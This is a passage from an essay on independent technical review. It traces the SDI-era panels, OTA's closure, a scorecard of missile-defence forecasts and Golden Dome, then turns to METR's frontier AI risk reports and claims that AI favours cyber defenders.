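Later in 2026 METR had more freedom over its conclusions but gave readers less detail about what companies had removed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant. Any company could also leave silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The review of Anthropic's survey was better in this respect because Anthropic, though it had a veto, let METR say publicly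 throughout that a review was under way. People would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact information but give it no general veto.

Some reviewers can avoid the bargain by using only public information. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of AI models. METR carried out three of them without the company's involvement, all on Chinese models that anyone could download. No company could have blocked those reports, but METR could not have used the same approach to test a model before its release.

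## Independence and political pressure

Reviewers who can publish whatever they like may still depend on a developer for money or a job, or have to answer a question the developer chose. In the debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative, both sides cited such ties, and reviewers' politics, to dismiss reports.

### Five kinds of independence

A review can be independent in its funding, membership, choice of question, access to information or publication without being independent in all of them. In the table, "yes" means that SDIO and the Defense Department had no control over that part of the review, "partly" means that they had some, and "no" means that they controlled it.

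| Review | Funding | Membership | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher, Hoffman and Eastport panels | No | No | No | No | No |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| APS study | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marshall Institute | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

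Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, offered to try to arrange federal money for the APS study, but the society used none. Physics Today reported that the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation gave $200,000 each and the society paid the rest. The society also chose the authors and wrote their instructions. The study scores "partly" on membership because some authors worked for government weapons laboratories.

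Congress funded OTA and gave it the questions to study. A board of twelve legislators, with equal numbers from each party and each chamber, approved its full reports. This arrangement kept OTA separate from the Pentagon but left it dependent on politicians who also voted on SDI's budget.

The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Marshall Institute both rate well in the table, but they reached opposite verdicts on SDI. A reviewer can be independent of the developer and still have firm opinions about the project. The Marshall Institute also had a personal link to SDI through its co-founder Frederick Seitz, who chaired the programme's scientific advisory committee.

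Private funding does not remove doubts about independence either. The Carnegie Corporation also paid for the book by Lakoff and York, which called SDI "a classic example of misplaced faith in the promise of technological salvation". York sat on the committee that reviewed the APS study. Nothing suggests that Carnegie dictated either text, but a supporter of SDI could reasonably have wondered whether the foundation would have funded a project more optimistic about SDI.

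### Experts with something at stake

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that Congress too often got its expert advice from the people who had conceived a programme, "the very scientists who will spend the money". Worries like his led Congress to create the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972.

Expertise and independence conflict most when people can learn about a technology only by working on it. Hardly anyone outside the weapons laboratories had studied the X-ray laser, for example, because it needed a nuclear explosion. Other lasers had large civilian uses, so the APS study's co-chairmen could judge a laser weapon without having built one. According to AIP, Bloembergen had won a Nobel Prize for laser spectroscopy and Patel had invented the carbon dioxide laser. AI falls between these two cases, because universities do a great deal of AI research but companies keep their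 strongest models to themselves.

The APS still wanted people who knew the military work. The study's 15 members included Petras Avizonis from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and Robert Clem and Bruce Miller from Sandia, which helps design nuclear weapons. Another member taught at West Point. The six-person review committee included Michael May of Livermore.

It also included sceptics such as York and Charles Townes, a pioneer of the laser who had publicly opposed SDI. Lowell Wood of Livermore argued to House Republicans that the report was not objective because some members of the study group and the review committee opposed the programme or had "expressed deep reservations in private".

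By that standard, Wood was not objective either. He and Gregory Canavan had told the same audience that they worked on missile defence because they thought it had a reasonable chance of success within a decade, and their laboratories received SDI money. A reviewer's prior opinion is a reason to check the review more carefully, as Canavan did. He told Physics Today that there had been "no cabal" and that "the fault is not in the panel's politics but in its math". Others could test his objections with a formula, regardless of who employed him.

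### Does a mixed panel cure bias?

One remedy for bias is to put supporters and opponents on the same panel. If both sign the report, its findings are hard to attribute to either side's bias. This helped the APS study a good deal. Its critics had trouble presenting it as the work of SDI's enemies because the technical director of the Air Force's laser division had helped write it.

The mixture did not prevent mistakes, though. The whole study group and its review committee missed the wrong figure for the fluoride laser, and Canavan, who belonged to neither, found it within a month. SDIO called the technical chapters "an objective independent appraisal" and objected mainly to the conclusions, which it considered "subjective and unduly pessimistic". Small teams had written the chapters, but everyone had to agree on the summary, where the error remained.

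Agreement on a text can also hide disagreement about what it means. The New York Times put the study on its front page under a headline about physicists' doubts and long delays, while Avizonis told an Albuquerque newspaper that it had shown the programme to be feasible. Both readings were possible because the study had concluded that nobody yet knew enough to decide.

Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, written for the Heritage Foundation, complained that opponents of SDI outnumbered sympathisers by about four to one on the advisory panel for OTA's missile-defence report. Whether that ratio is evidence of bias depends on what qualified experts thought of SDI. OTA's panels usually had 12 to 20 members. If 80% of qualified experts were sceptical, a randomly chosen panel of 20 would have included 16 sceptics on average. If only half were sceptical, a random panel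 of that size would have included 16 or more less than 1% of the time, and Warner would have had good grounds for suspicion.

Nobody had a reliable count of how many experts held each view. Even with one, matching the panel to the profession would have reproduced any prejudices the profession had, and splitting the panel evenly might have made a fringe view look respectable. The panel also had less power than the complaint implies, because, as Warner explained, OTA's staff wrote the report and decided which of the panel's criticisms to accept.

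Warner suggested letting the panel veto all or part of a report that it judged biased, and printing dissenting comments. A veto would have helped whichever faction most wanted to keep material from being published. Printing dissents is a much better idea because it shows readers where the experts disagree and why. The published debate between Canavan and the study's co-chairmen worked similarly, and it narrowed the dispute over particle beams more than the study group's varied membership had.

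### Pledges and rival reports

In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating pledges neither to seek nor to accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. Thousands of professors and researchers signed, including more than half of the faculty in the country's top twenty physics departments. The signers said a dependable defence of the population was not technically feasible. They also feared that universities' names would lend the programme credibility in Congress.

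The pledge protected signers from one kind of pressure, since SDIO could not threaten to withdraw a grant they had refused. But it publicly committed them to a verdict on the technology, which made any later review by a signer easy to dismiss. A boycott can also make a good mixed panel harder to assemble, because if sceptics stay away from a programme, the people who know its details will mostly be those who believe in it.

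Supporters also organised. Seitz founded the Marshall Institute with the physicists Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, and its 1987 report estimated that a three-layer defence costing about $121 billion could stop about 93% of Soviet warheads. At that rate, about 700 of 10,000 warheads would still get through, so the defence would fall well short of the shield in Reagan's speech. The report was still useful because it gave an interception rate, a cost and a rough date that critics could challenge.

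### The APS Council's statement

On 24 April 1987, the day after the society released the study of beam weapons, its governing council adopted its own statement on SDI. The Council repeated four of the study's findings and added concerns that it said went beyond them. It warned that even a very small percentage of nuclear weapons getting through would cause unprecedented death and suffering, that an effective defence was probably decades away, if it ever came, and that building early versions risked enormous waste. The Council concluded that SDI should not control American security planning or arms control, and that there should be "no early commitment" to deploying it.

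Seitz told House Republicans that this statement was "twice removed from the technical facts" and was a political declaration as well as a scientific one. He thought scientific societies should stay out of national politics, and compared the publication of the study with the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis. Strategic Defense Initiative Organization officials added that the Council had not consulted several of the study's authors.

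The comparison with Nazi Germany was absurd, but Seitz was right that the Council had gone further than the study. The study had left out interceptors, so it could not support a judgement against deploying them early. Other parts of the Council's statement did not depend on the study. Anyone can work out what a small percentage of 10,000 warheads would do to a country, and physicists have no special authority on the political question of how much weight SDI should carry in arms control.

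Most of the people who carried out the study were also unhappy. *The APS Council and the DEW study* (Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues, 1987) is an open letter to the society's president, Val Fitch, signed by 14 of the 17 people listed on the study's title page, including both chairmen. They objected to seeing their findings on the same page as opinions on "matters neither we nor they studied", and asked physicists to read the report itself.

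Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who had led an APS study of nuclear reactor accidents, wrote in the same issue that the Council should have waited at least six months. When he presented his study, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked him four times whether to change the rules on emergency planning. Each time Wilson replied that his group had not examined the question in detail, though its members would gladly give their personal opinions the next day.

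Fitch answered that the Council had been planning a statement for more than two years and had always decided to wait for the study. The Pentagon happened to clear the study shortly before one of the Council's infrequent meetings. He conceded that it might have been better not to restate the study's conclusions, and that the timing may have helped people intent on discrediting it. He had seen only one reference to the statement in the press, so it probably did little to confuse the general public. It was more useful to opponents, and when Holmes demanded in May that the society withdraw the study, he cited the Council's remarks as further evidence against it.

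Critics also accused the society of censorship. Seitz said he had spoken to the editor of the journal about to print the study and thought a timely rebuttal was unlikely to appear. Edward Teller later told an interviewer that the society had refused to publish the critics' arguments alongside the report. Bloembergen, in *Letters*, a reply in The Scientist, called the accusation damaging and unjustified. The society did not silence Canavan, since Physics Today printed his criticisms at length that November, although the study had already appeared in the journal by then.

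### Heritage's case against OTA

OTA had come under attack three years earlier over Ashton Carter's paper on beam weapons. Warner charged that at least one part of OTA had put "the political goal of discrediting SDI" ahead of balanced analysis and had revealed secrets.

Part of Warner's evidence concerned people's opinions. Carter had co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Thomas Karas, who managed OTA's next missile-defence report, had written a book that rejected space lasers as protection against nuclear war. When the Pentagon formally asked OTA to withdraw Carter's paper, OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside experts, who advised him to keep it. They were Townes; William Perry, who had run the Pentagon's research programme; and Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general. Warner said that all three were unsympathetic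 to missile defence. Gibbons would have been wise to include a supporter of SDI. But none of this shows that anyone at OTA set out to reach a particular conclusion, and Perry and Kent both had experience of weapons development.

His evidence about procedure was stronger. Because Carter's work was a "background paper", OTA could publish it without its board's approval. It cost $29,700, just below the $30,000 the director could spend on his own authority. Nobody at the Defense or Energy departments formally cleared it. An Army official read it informally and warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, but OTA published it without consulting those offices. Politicians and journalists then treated one consultant's findings as OTA's official verdict, and Gibbons encouraged this by reading long passages from it to a Senate committee.

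Some of Warner's remedies were sensible, such as printing the criticised agency's comments at the back of a report, as the General Accounting Office already did. Others would have given politicians more control by letting OTA's board approve every publication and help choose the panels and reviewers. Any reviewer needs protection against its own mistakes, but if elected supporters and opponents of a programme must approve every finding about it, uncomfortable findings may never be published.

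Senator Orrin Hatch, a member of the board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. Another member, Ted Stevens, warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking up such partisan subjects.

### Why OTA closed

Congress cut off OTA's funding in 1995, and some evidence connects this to OTA's work on SDI. OTA's 1988 report was front-page news in Washington, and Shuger's magazine profile *How to revolutionize Washington with 140 people* suggested that the report might already have defeated SDI. According to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*, many Republicans thought OTA favoured the Democrats and particularly resented its sceptical reports on SDI. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and closed OTA the next year.

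Most accounts of the closure give other reasons. Republican leaders had promised to shrink the government, and Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (1995), written while OTA was still open, quotes their argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. Opponents had made the same complaint about duplication before OTA existed. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, describes duplication as the critics' central charge and lists several others, including bias, slowness and cost. The Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the saving "largely symbolic"; OTA's whole budget for 1985 had been only $15.55 million.

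The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* also names political symbolism as by far the main reason for OTA's closure, with suspicions of bias second. It notes that the votes were close and did not follow party lines. Harry Reid, a Democrat, strongly criticized OTA. Stevens, who had warned in 1984 of OTA's destruction, was among the Republicans who supported it.

OTA's work on SDI probably lost it some supporters, and a few supporters can matter in a close vote. But by the time of the vote, seven years had passed since the 1988 report, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and SDIO had been renamed and given a different main task. The evidence does not show that OTA would have survived if it had never written about missile defence.

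The argument that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated other bodies' work looks weak in hindsight. OTA completed 15 to 20 full assessments a year in the mid-1980s. The General Accounting Office, one of the bodies that critics expected to take over its work, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

### The Pentagon's test office in 2025

Duplication was also the official reason for a more recent cut to the Pentagon office that oversees realistic tests of new weapons. Congress created the office in 1983, the year of Reagan's speech, to oversee these tests and report on them to both legislators and the defence secretary. The office is not fully independent, because it belongs to the department that buys the weapons, but its director does not answer to the managers whose programmes it examines.

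In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors. He said that a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Unnamed officials told reporters that the cuts were also partly a response to the office's recent decision to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's plan for a missile defence of the whole United States.

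The timing makes this link more plausible than the one between SDI and OTA's closure, but it still rests on anonymous sources. Whatever the motive, an office with half the staff and no contractors can observe fewer tests and analyse less data, and Golden Dome is only one of many programmes it covers.

### Why overstatement recurs

Herbert Lin, a Stanford physicist who once worked for the House Armed Services Committee, thinks the way the United States buys weapons regularly produces exaggerated claims. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) attributes these claims to psychology, military culture and competition for money.

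The psychological part is motivated reasoning. People tend to accept a claim they want to believe on little evidence but hold out for proof of an unwelcome one. Lin applies this to what York called the fallacy of the last move, the belief that a new weapon will give a lasting advantage because the enemy will not find a way to counter it. In the early 1970s, for example, American officials expected to keep their lead in missiles that carry several warheads, but the Soviet Union soon built its own, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads.

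Military culture encourages a "can-do" attitude, which is more useful in battle than in a feasibility study. In one of Lin's examples from SDI, Abrahamson said that almost any technical goal was within reach "if we just decide to do it". In another, Caspar Weinberger seemed to treat the desire for a shield as evidence that one could be built, saying the goal was so desirable that the country would solve any problems along the way.

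The third cause is that even a manager who is not deluded has good reason to play down problems, because a programme that loses its funding never gets to prove its worth. Lin points out that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a manager is misleading them or sincerely hopeful, and that the effect on spending may be the same.

Competition can produce overstatement even when every forecast is honest. Suppose five teams propose weapons that would each cost $10 billion, and they estimate the costs at $7 billion, $8.5 billion, $10 billion, $11.5 billion and $13 billion. The average estimate is right. But if Congress picks the cheapest proposal, it will choose the team with the largest underestimate, and the weapon will cost 43% more than promised.

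Lin lists several failed promises. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of the Nike-X missile defence. Its successor, Safeguard, opened at a single site in 1975 and closed within months. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun before cancelling it in 2021. In a smaller example involving AI, an experimental program for finding surface-to-surface missiles was trained on images of a single missile seen at a slant. When it had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, yet reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers.

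These cases show that overstatement is common, but they can't be used to estimate its frequency because Lin chose them to illustrate the pattern. He also describes a case in which the doubters were wrong. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system now known as GPS because its future users had not formally established that they needed it, yet nearly every American military vehicle and aircraft now relies on it. Lin thinks people tend to overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, so a reviewer who always assumed the worst would also make serious mistakes.

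He recommends independent technical reviews early in a programme and throughout its development, along with teams to look for its weaknesses. He would also release money in stages, as the technology passes tests agreed in advance. This works only if someone other than the programme's manager decides whether the technology has passed.

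## Whether the verdicts held up

Nearly forty years after the main reviews of SDI, no country has a shield like the one Reagan described. This seems to support the sceptics but doesn't prove them right, because a shield can go unbuilt for reasons unrelated to physics. Some of the reviewers' forecasts were also too vague or conditional to judge right or wrong.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a date. The Fletcher panel's "great but not insurmountable" had none, so no run of failures could prove it false.

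A forecast can be fairly tested only if its conditions were met. If a panel says that engineers could build a defence in ten years with $10 billion a year, and Congress provides $3 billion, the lack of a defence ten years later is weak evidence against the panel. The forecast also must not have caused its own result. If reviewers persuade Congress to cancel a weapon, they can't cite its absence as proof that it would have failed.

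Even a forecast that meets all these requirements may come true too easily to be strong evidence. Suppose a reader in 1987 thought there was a 50% chance that beam weapons were feasible by 2000. If they were infeasible, nobody would deploy them by then. If they were feasible, there might still be an 80% chance that money or politics would keep them out of service. Seeing no beam weapons in 2000 should then raise the reader's probability that they were infeasible from 50% to only about 56%.

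### The scorecard

| Who | Forecast | Condition | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher panel (1983) | Challenges "not insurmountable" | A major research effort | No shield so far | Impossible to score without a date |
| SDIO (1986–87) | First deployment possible in the early 1990s | A decision to deploy | No deployment in the 1990s | Date missed, but the condition failed too |
| Marshall Institute (1987) | Three layers in the 1990s could stop 93% of warheads | A decision to deploy | No deployment in the 1990s | Date missed; nobody tested the 93% |
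| APS study (1987) | No substantial beam defence before 2000 | None | None by 2000, or by late 2026 | Right, but easy |
| OTA (1988) | Phase one could not start before 1995 | None | No deployment in the 1990s | Right, but easy |
| OTA (1988) | Phase one would stop a modest fraction of warheads at most | Somebody builds it | Nobody did | Impossible to score |
| OTA (1988) | Significant probability of catastrophic software failure | Use in a nuclear war | No such war | Impossible to score |

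The reviewers were clearly right only when they predicted that something would not happen soon. The Office of Technology Assessment also forecast, more boldly, that with bigger budgets researchers might learn by the mid-to-late 1990s whether beam weapons were feasible and whether sensors could tell warheads from decoys. Budgets stayed roughly flat and the programme ended in 1993, so that forecast was never tested.

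OTA also thought software engineering was improving too slowly to ease SDI's problems much "in the foreseeable future". AI that writes programs and proofs has since eased some of those problems, though not that of hidden countermeasures.

### How SDI ended

On 29 January 1991 President George H. W. Bush told Congress that he was redirecting SDI towards defending against limited attacks, such as an accidental launch or a few missiles from a small country. The new plan was to stop up to about 200 warheads with about 750 interceptors on the ground and 1,000 in orbit. The largest attack the Fletcher panel had considered was 150 times bigger. The orbiting interceptors, known as Brilliant Pebbles, would each have flown alone, so that an attacker could not destroy ten by hitting one satellite.

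In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin declared the Star Wars era over. He renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and made short-range missiles its first priority. Work on Brilliant Pebbles ended that year.

The first phase of SDI would have put hundreds of satellites in orbit, most carrying about ten interceptors, and thousands more interceptors on the ground. The United States now has 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles, in Alaska and California, and none in orbit. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, describes a constellation that companies are competing to build but does not yet exist.

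### The laser that worked

One beam weapon that got a proper trial was the Airborne Laser, an iodine laser of about a megawatt in a converted Boeing 747. The Air Force began work on it in 1996, and in February 2010 it destroyed a short-range missile whose engine was still burning. The best iodine laser in the 1987 APS study had produced 5 kilowatts, so engineers had increased the power of iodine lasers about 200 times in 23 years.

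The Airborne Laser showed that a laser could shoot down a missile, which the APS study group had not ruled out. The group's estimate of the power needed to defend against a Soviet attack was about 500 times the Airborne Laser's power.

A second APS study group, which reported in 2003, had looked at the aircraft itself. It calculated that the laser could destroy a liquid-fuelled intercontinental missile from about 600 kilometres away, but a tougher solid-fuelled one from only about 300, so the aircraft would have to circle close to the launch site, perhaps inside enemy airspace. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates raised much the same objection in Congress and said the laser would need 20 to 30 times more power to work from a useful distance. Two more attempts to shoot down missiles failed in 2010, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2011 after spending about $5 billion.

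This outcome is much stronger evidence that the physicists were right than the empty table entries for the 1990s are. The government paid for the weapon and the engineers made it work, but it fell short for the reason the 2003 group had given.

### The interceptors that hit

The ground-based interceptors have a longer record. They collide with warheads in midcourse, as the Army's interceptor did in 1984. Between 1999 and the end of 2023, they hit in 12 of 20 intercept tests, excluding one in which the target failed. With so few tests, the true hit rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The first test against a target with intercontinental range came only in 2017, and the interceptor hit. *US plans first test of ICBM intercept, with North Korea on mind* (Burns, 2017) reported before the test that planners were thinking of North Korea.

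The tests hit 12 of 20 targets, or 60%, and three independent layers that each stop 59% of the warheads reaching them would together stop 93%. But the tests were easier than the attack the Marshall Institute's layers were meant to stop. They usually involved a single warhead, at a time and place the crew broadly expected, while the layers had to stop 59% of thousands arriving together. The government also built only one of the three layers.

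Firing several interceptors at each warhead helps. If four are fired at a warhead and each has an independent 60% chance of hitting, all four will miss 2.6% of the time. Doing this against ten warheads uses 40 of the 44 interceptors and leaves a 23% chance that at least one warhead gets through. A decoy that diverted all four interceptors would make these odds much worse.

A replacement interceptor is under development. It was 18 months late because of problems with its rocket motor, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026).

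### Later reviews

The 2003 study group examined every way of hitting a missile in its boost phase, including the interceptors that the 1987 study had left out. Its main finding was how little time the defender has. A liquid-fuelled missile burns for about four minutes and a solid-fuelled one for about three, and the defender spends part of that detecting the launch and working out the missile's course. Interceptors on land or at sea could sometimes reach a slow liquid-fuelled missile if they were close enough. The group found no practical option against solid-fuelled missiles. Interceptors in orbit could get closer, but covering North Korea or Iran would take a thousand or more, because most of them would be out of position at any moment, as with Carter's lasers.

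In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reached a similar verdict on boost-phase defence in a study requested by Congress. It estimated that even a limited system of about 650 satellites would cost around $300 billion over twenty years. The committee did not oppose missile defence in general. A retired head of Lockheed's missile business co-chaired it, and it recommended a new interceptor, better radars and a third launch site in the north-eastern United States. It also thought the existing ground-based system was fragile and poorly designed for its cost.

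The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examined the narrower question of whether current or proposed American systems could stop one North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession. The study group included physicists from Los Alamos and Livermore and a co-chair affiliated with the Union of Concerned Scientists. The study did not consider attacks by Russia or China, and it assumed that each North Korean missile would carry a single warhead that could not manoeuvre.

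Even so, the group judged that American defences had little capability and would probably still have little in 15 years. It estimated that the US had spent about $400 billion in 2020 dollars on missile defence over more than 65 years, and found that no system had been "shown to be effective against realistic ICBM threats". Countermeasures were again a large part of the reason. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* quotes the physicists' conclusion that the ground-based interceptors can't be relied on against "more than the simplest attacks".

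This forecast is much easier to score than the Fletcher panel's because it specifies the attacker, the number of missiles, and a date. The report first came out in 2022, so the 15 years end in 2037, or in 2040 if they run from the revised edition.

### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025. When he announced the plans that May, he spoke of "forever ending" the missile threat (Moric, 2025, *Dome of Delusion*). He put the cost at $175 billion and expected the system to be "fully operational before the end of my term" (Associated Press, 2026), which is in January 2029.

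The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, estimated in May 2026 that a system with the abilities Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Interceptors in orbit account for 60% of that. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) gives the calculation. To engage ten missiles launched almost together, CBO assumed 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. They have to fly so low that air resistance ends their service after five years, so twenty years takes four generations, or 31,200 satellites. These cost $686 billion of the $720 billion CBO estimated for developing, deploying and maintaining this layer.

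The same figures give a rough version of the Nitze cost test. CBO's constellation has 780 satellites for each missile, which cost about $17 billion, excluding replacements. The defence fails the test if an enemy can add a missile to the same salvo for less than that, and missiles cost far less. Missiles spread over a wide area would need fewer extra satellites each, because a satellite out of reach of one launch site may be close to another. Wilkins (2026) ignores this in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, and multiplies the American Physical Society's figure of at least 1,600 interceptors for one solid-fuelled missile by 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to get 1.2 million interceptors.

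General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says it will cost $185 billion and that outside estimates misunderstand the design. Outside estimators could hardly have avoided misunderstanding it, since his office first briefed CBO on 24 September 2026, four months after CBO published its estimate (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). CBO suggested that the Pentagon might be planning something smaller than the president had ordered.

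The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that Guetlein set out two stages for Golden Dome in September. The first, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to protect against small states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The second, due in 2035, will add newer technology, including beam weapons. SDI's goal had shrunk in much the same way by 1987. At a hearing in September, Senator Angus King asked "who is protected and who isn't?"

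Tests of the orbiting interceptors are at an early stage. In August, Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests, which involved moving data from sensors to interceptors and running spacecraft engines. Not every contractor had to demonstrate the same things. Flight tests will begin in 2027, and to pass them a company must get an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting an accelerating missile. DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026) reports that Guetlein has said he will not build these interceptors if they prove unaffordable, a useful commitment that would be more useful if it specified a price.

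Golden Dome may eventually provide the fair test that SDI never did. Its narrower goal includes the kind of attack the physicists analysed, and both of its deadlines fall before the end of the period their forecast covers. However, outsiders will need the test data. Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but details of the tests are hard to come by, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Senators have asked for an independent cost estimate.

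Politics could also prevent the forecast from being tested. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, lists Golden Dome's price, partisan disputes and its association with Trump among the dangers to the programme. If a later president cancels it for those reasons, the cancellation would not be evidence that the sceptics were right.

### The supporters' reply

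Supporters of SDI have several answers to anyone who says that history proved the critics right.

SDI's defenders say the programme never got the money it needed. OTA agreed in 1988 that SDI had spent only a fraction of what the Fletcher panel thought necessary just to find out whether a defence was feasible. This is a good explanation for SDIO's missed dates. It also weakens the case that the APS study was right, because the study's forecast of a decade or more assumed intensive research. The argument is less persuasive about decoys, because more money for sensors does not stop the attacker from buying better decoys.

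A related argument concerns launch costs. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a panel that thought 500 to 1,000 small satellites could track and intercept missiles, and quoted one speaker who said SDI had failed partly because launching thousands of satellites cost too much. Launches have since become far cheaper. When CBO repriced older designs for orbiting interceptors in 2025, lower launch costs cut the total by roughly a third. But the interceptors themselves now make up most of the cost, as the title of Albon (2025), *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, suggests.

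Supporters also point out that the United States no longer needed the shield after the Soviet Union collapsed. That explains why nobody built it, so the lack of a large shield is almost no evidence about whether one was feasible. But the collapse also made the job much easier. For most of the time since, American planners have been trying to stop a handful of missiles from a poor country, and independent reviewers still doubt that they can do so reliably.

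Critics who mocked the idea of hitting a bullet with a bullet were wrong. Israel's Iron Dome reportedly destroys 80–90% of the short-range rockets it engages. The Union of Concerned Scientists says these successes are not evidence for Golden Dome. An intercontinental warhead arrives much faster, and a defence that lets through one conventional rocket in ten saves many lives, but letting through one nuclear warhead in ten could still mean the loss of a city. The APS and OTA reviewers had not denied that interceptors could hit their targets, so these successes do little to undermine their conclusions.

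The last objection is that the critics helped to end the programme. They probably had some effect on Congress. But SDIO shifted its emphasis from lasers to interceptors before the APS study came out, and the Air Force still spent 15 years on the Airborne Laser despite the study. The objection is stronger against OTA, whose warnings about software and survivability concerned a system that Congress then declined to build.

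### When the sceptics were wrong

Eminent scientists have also dismissed weapons that later worked. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody knew how to send an atomic bomb accurately from one continent to another by rocket, and that Americans could "leave that out of our thinking". The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile less than twelve years later.

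Bush was right about 1945. Germany's V-2 rocket had carried about a tonne some 300 kilometres. An atomic bomb weighed more than four tonnes, and Bush was discussing a range of 3,000 miles (about 4,800 kilometres), roughly 15 times as far. But he wrongly treated these requirements as fixed. Hydrogen bombs were soon far more powerful for their weight, and they destroyed such a wide area that a missile could miss by several kilometres and still destroy its target. In 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised the Air Force to relax its accuracy requirement for that reason. Soviet engineers instead built a rocket big enough to carry a heavy warhead.

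Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, made a similar mistake in 1943. He doubted reports of a large German rocket, partly because British experts assumed it would use solid fuel, which would have made it enormous. The Germans used liquid fuel, and V-2s began landing on London the next year.

Bush and Cherwell each ruled out a goal because the designs they knew looked hopeless. Bush's advice gave Americans no reason to reconsider. The 1987 study group limited its verdict to beam weapons and published how far each laser fell short, so a reader could notice if one of the gaps closed.

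Rocket designers also faced a different kind of problem, because gravity and heat do not adapt as an attacker does. This is a reason to expect pessimism about defences to hold up longer than pessimism about machines, at least where countermeasures stay cheap. But such pessimism can still be wrong, especially if the threat changes. The requirement for a missile shield fell sharply in 1991, when the government decided to plan for 200 warheads instead of many thousands, and earlier verdicts about the larger attack did not settle whether a shield could stop the smaller one.

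Sceptics of AI defences are more likely than SDI's reviewers were to be proved wrong by later advances, as Bush was, because one general improvement in AI can remove several obstacles at once. A reviewer who finds that today's models can't protect a hospital network should therefore list the failures behind the verdict and set a date, probably months away, to repeat the test.

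## The claim that AI favours cyber defenders

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, expects AI to help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, quotes Anthropic's forecast that "defense capabilities will dominate" and leave the world's software more secure. In its May update *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic looked forward to a world in which "hacking is far less prevalent". OpenAI is funding similar work through a programme called Daybreak, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes a more limited claim. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Horne says AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever", but he also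 expects many more attacks.

None of these statements gives a level of protection or a date, but a reviewer can still test the claim by splitting it into steps. Protecting against a software flaw means finding it, confirming that it is real, fixing the code and installing the fix on affected computers, all before an attacker uses the flaw. Speeding up one step may not help much. If finding a flaw takes 50 days, confirming it 5, fixing it 15 and installing the fix 100, searching a hundred times faster cuts the total only from 170 days to about 120.

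### Finding and confirming flaws

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June.

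The partners mostly search their own software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German news article, points out that outsiders can follow only the open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own code and quietly repairs it, Anthropic's public figures don't include the flaw.

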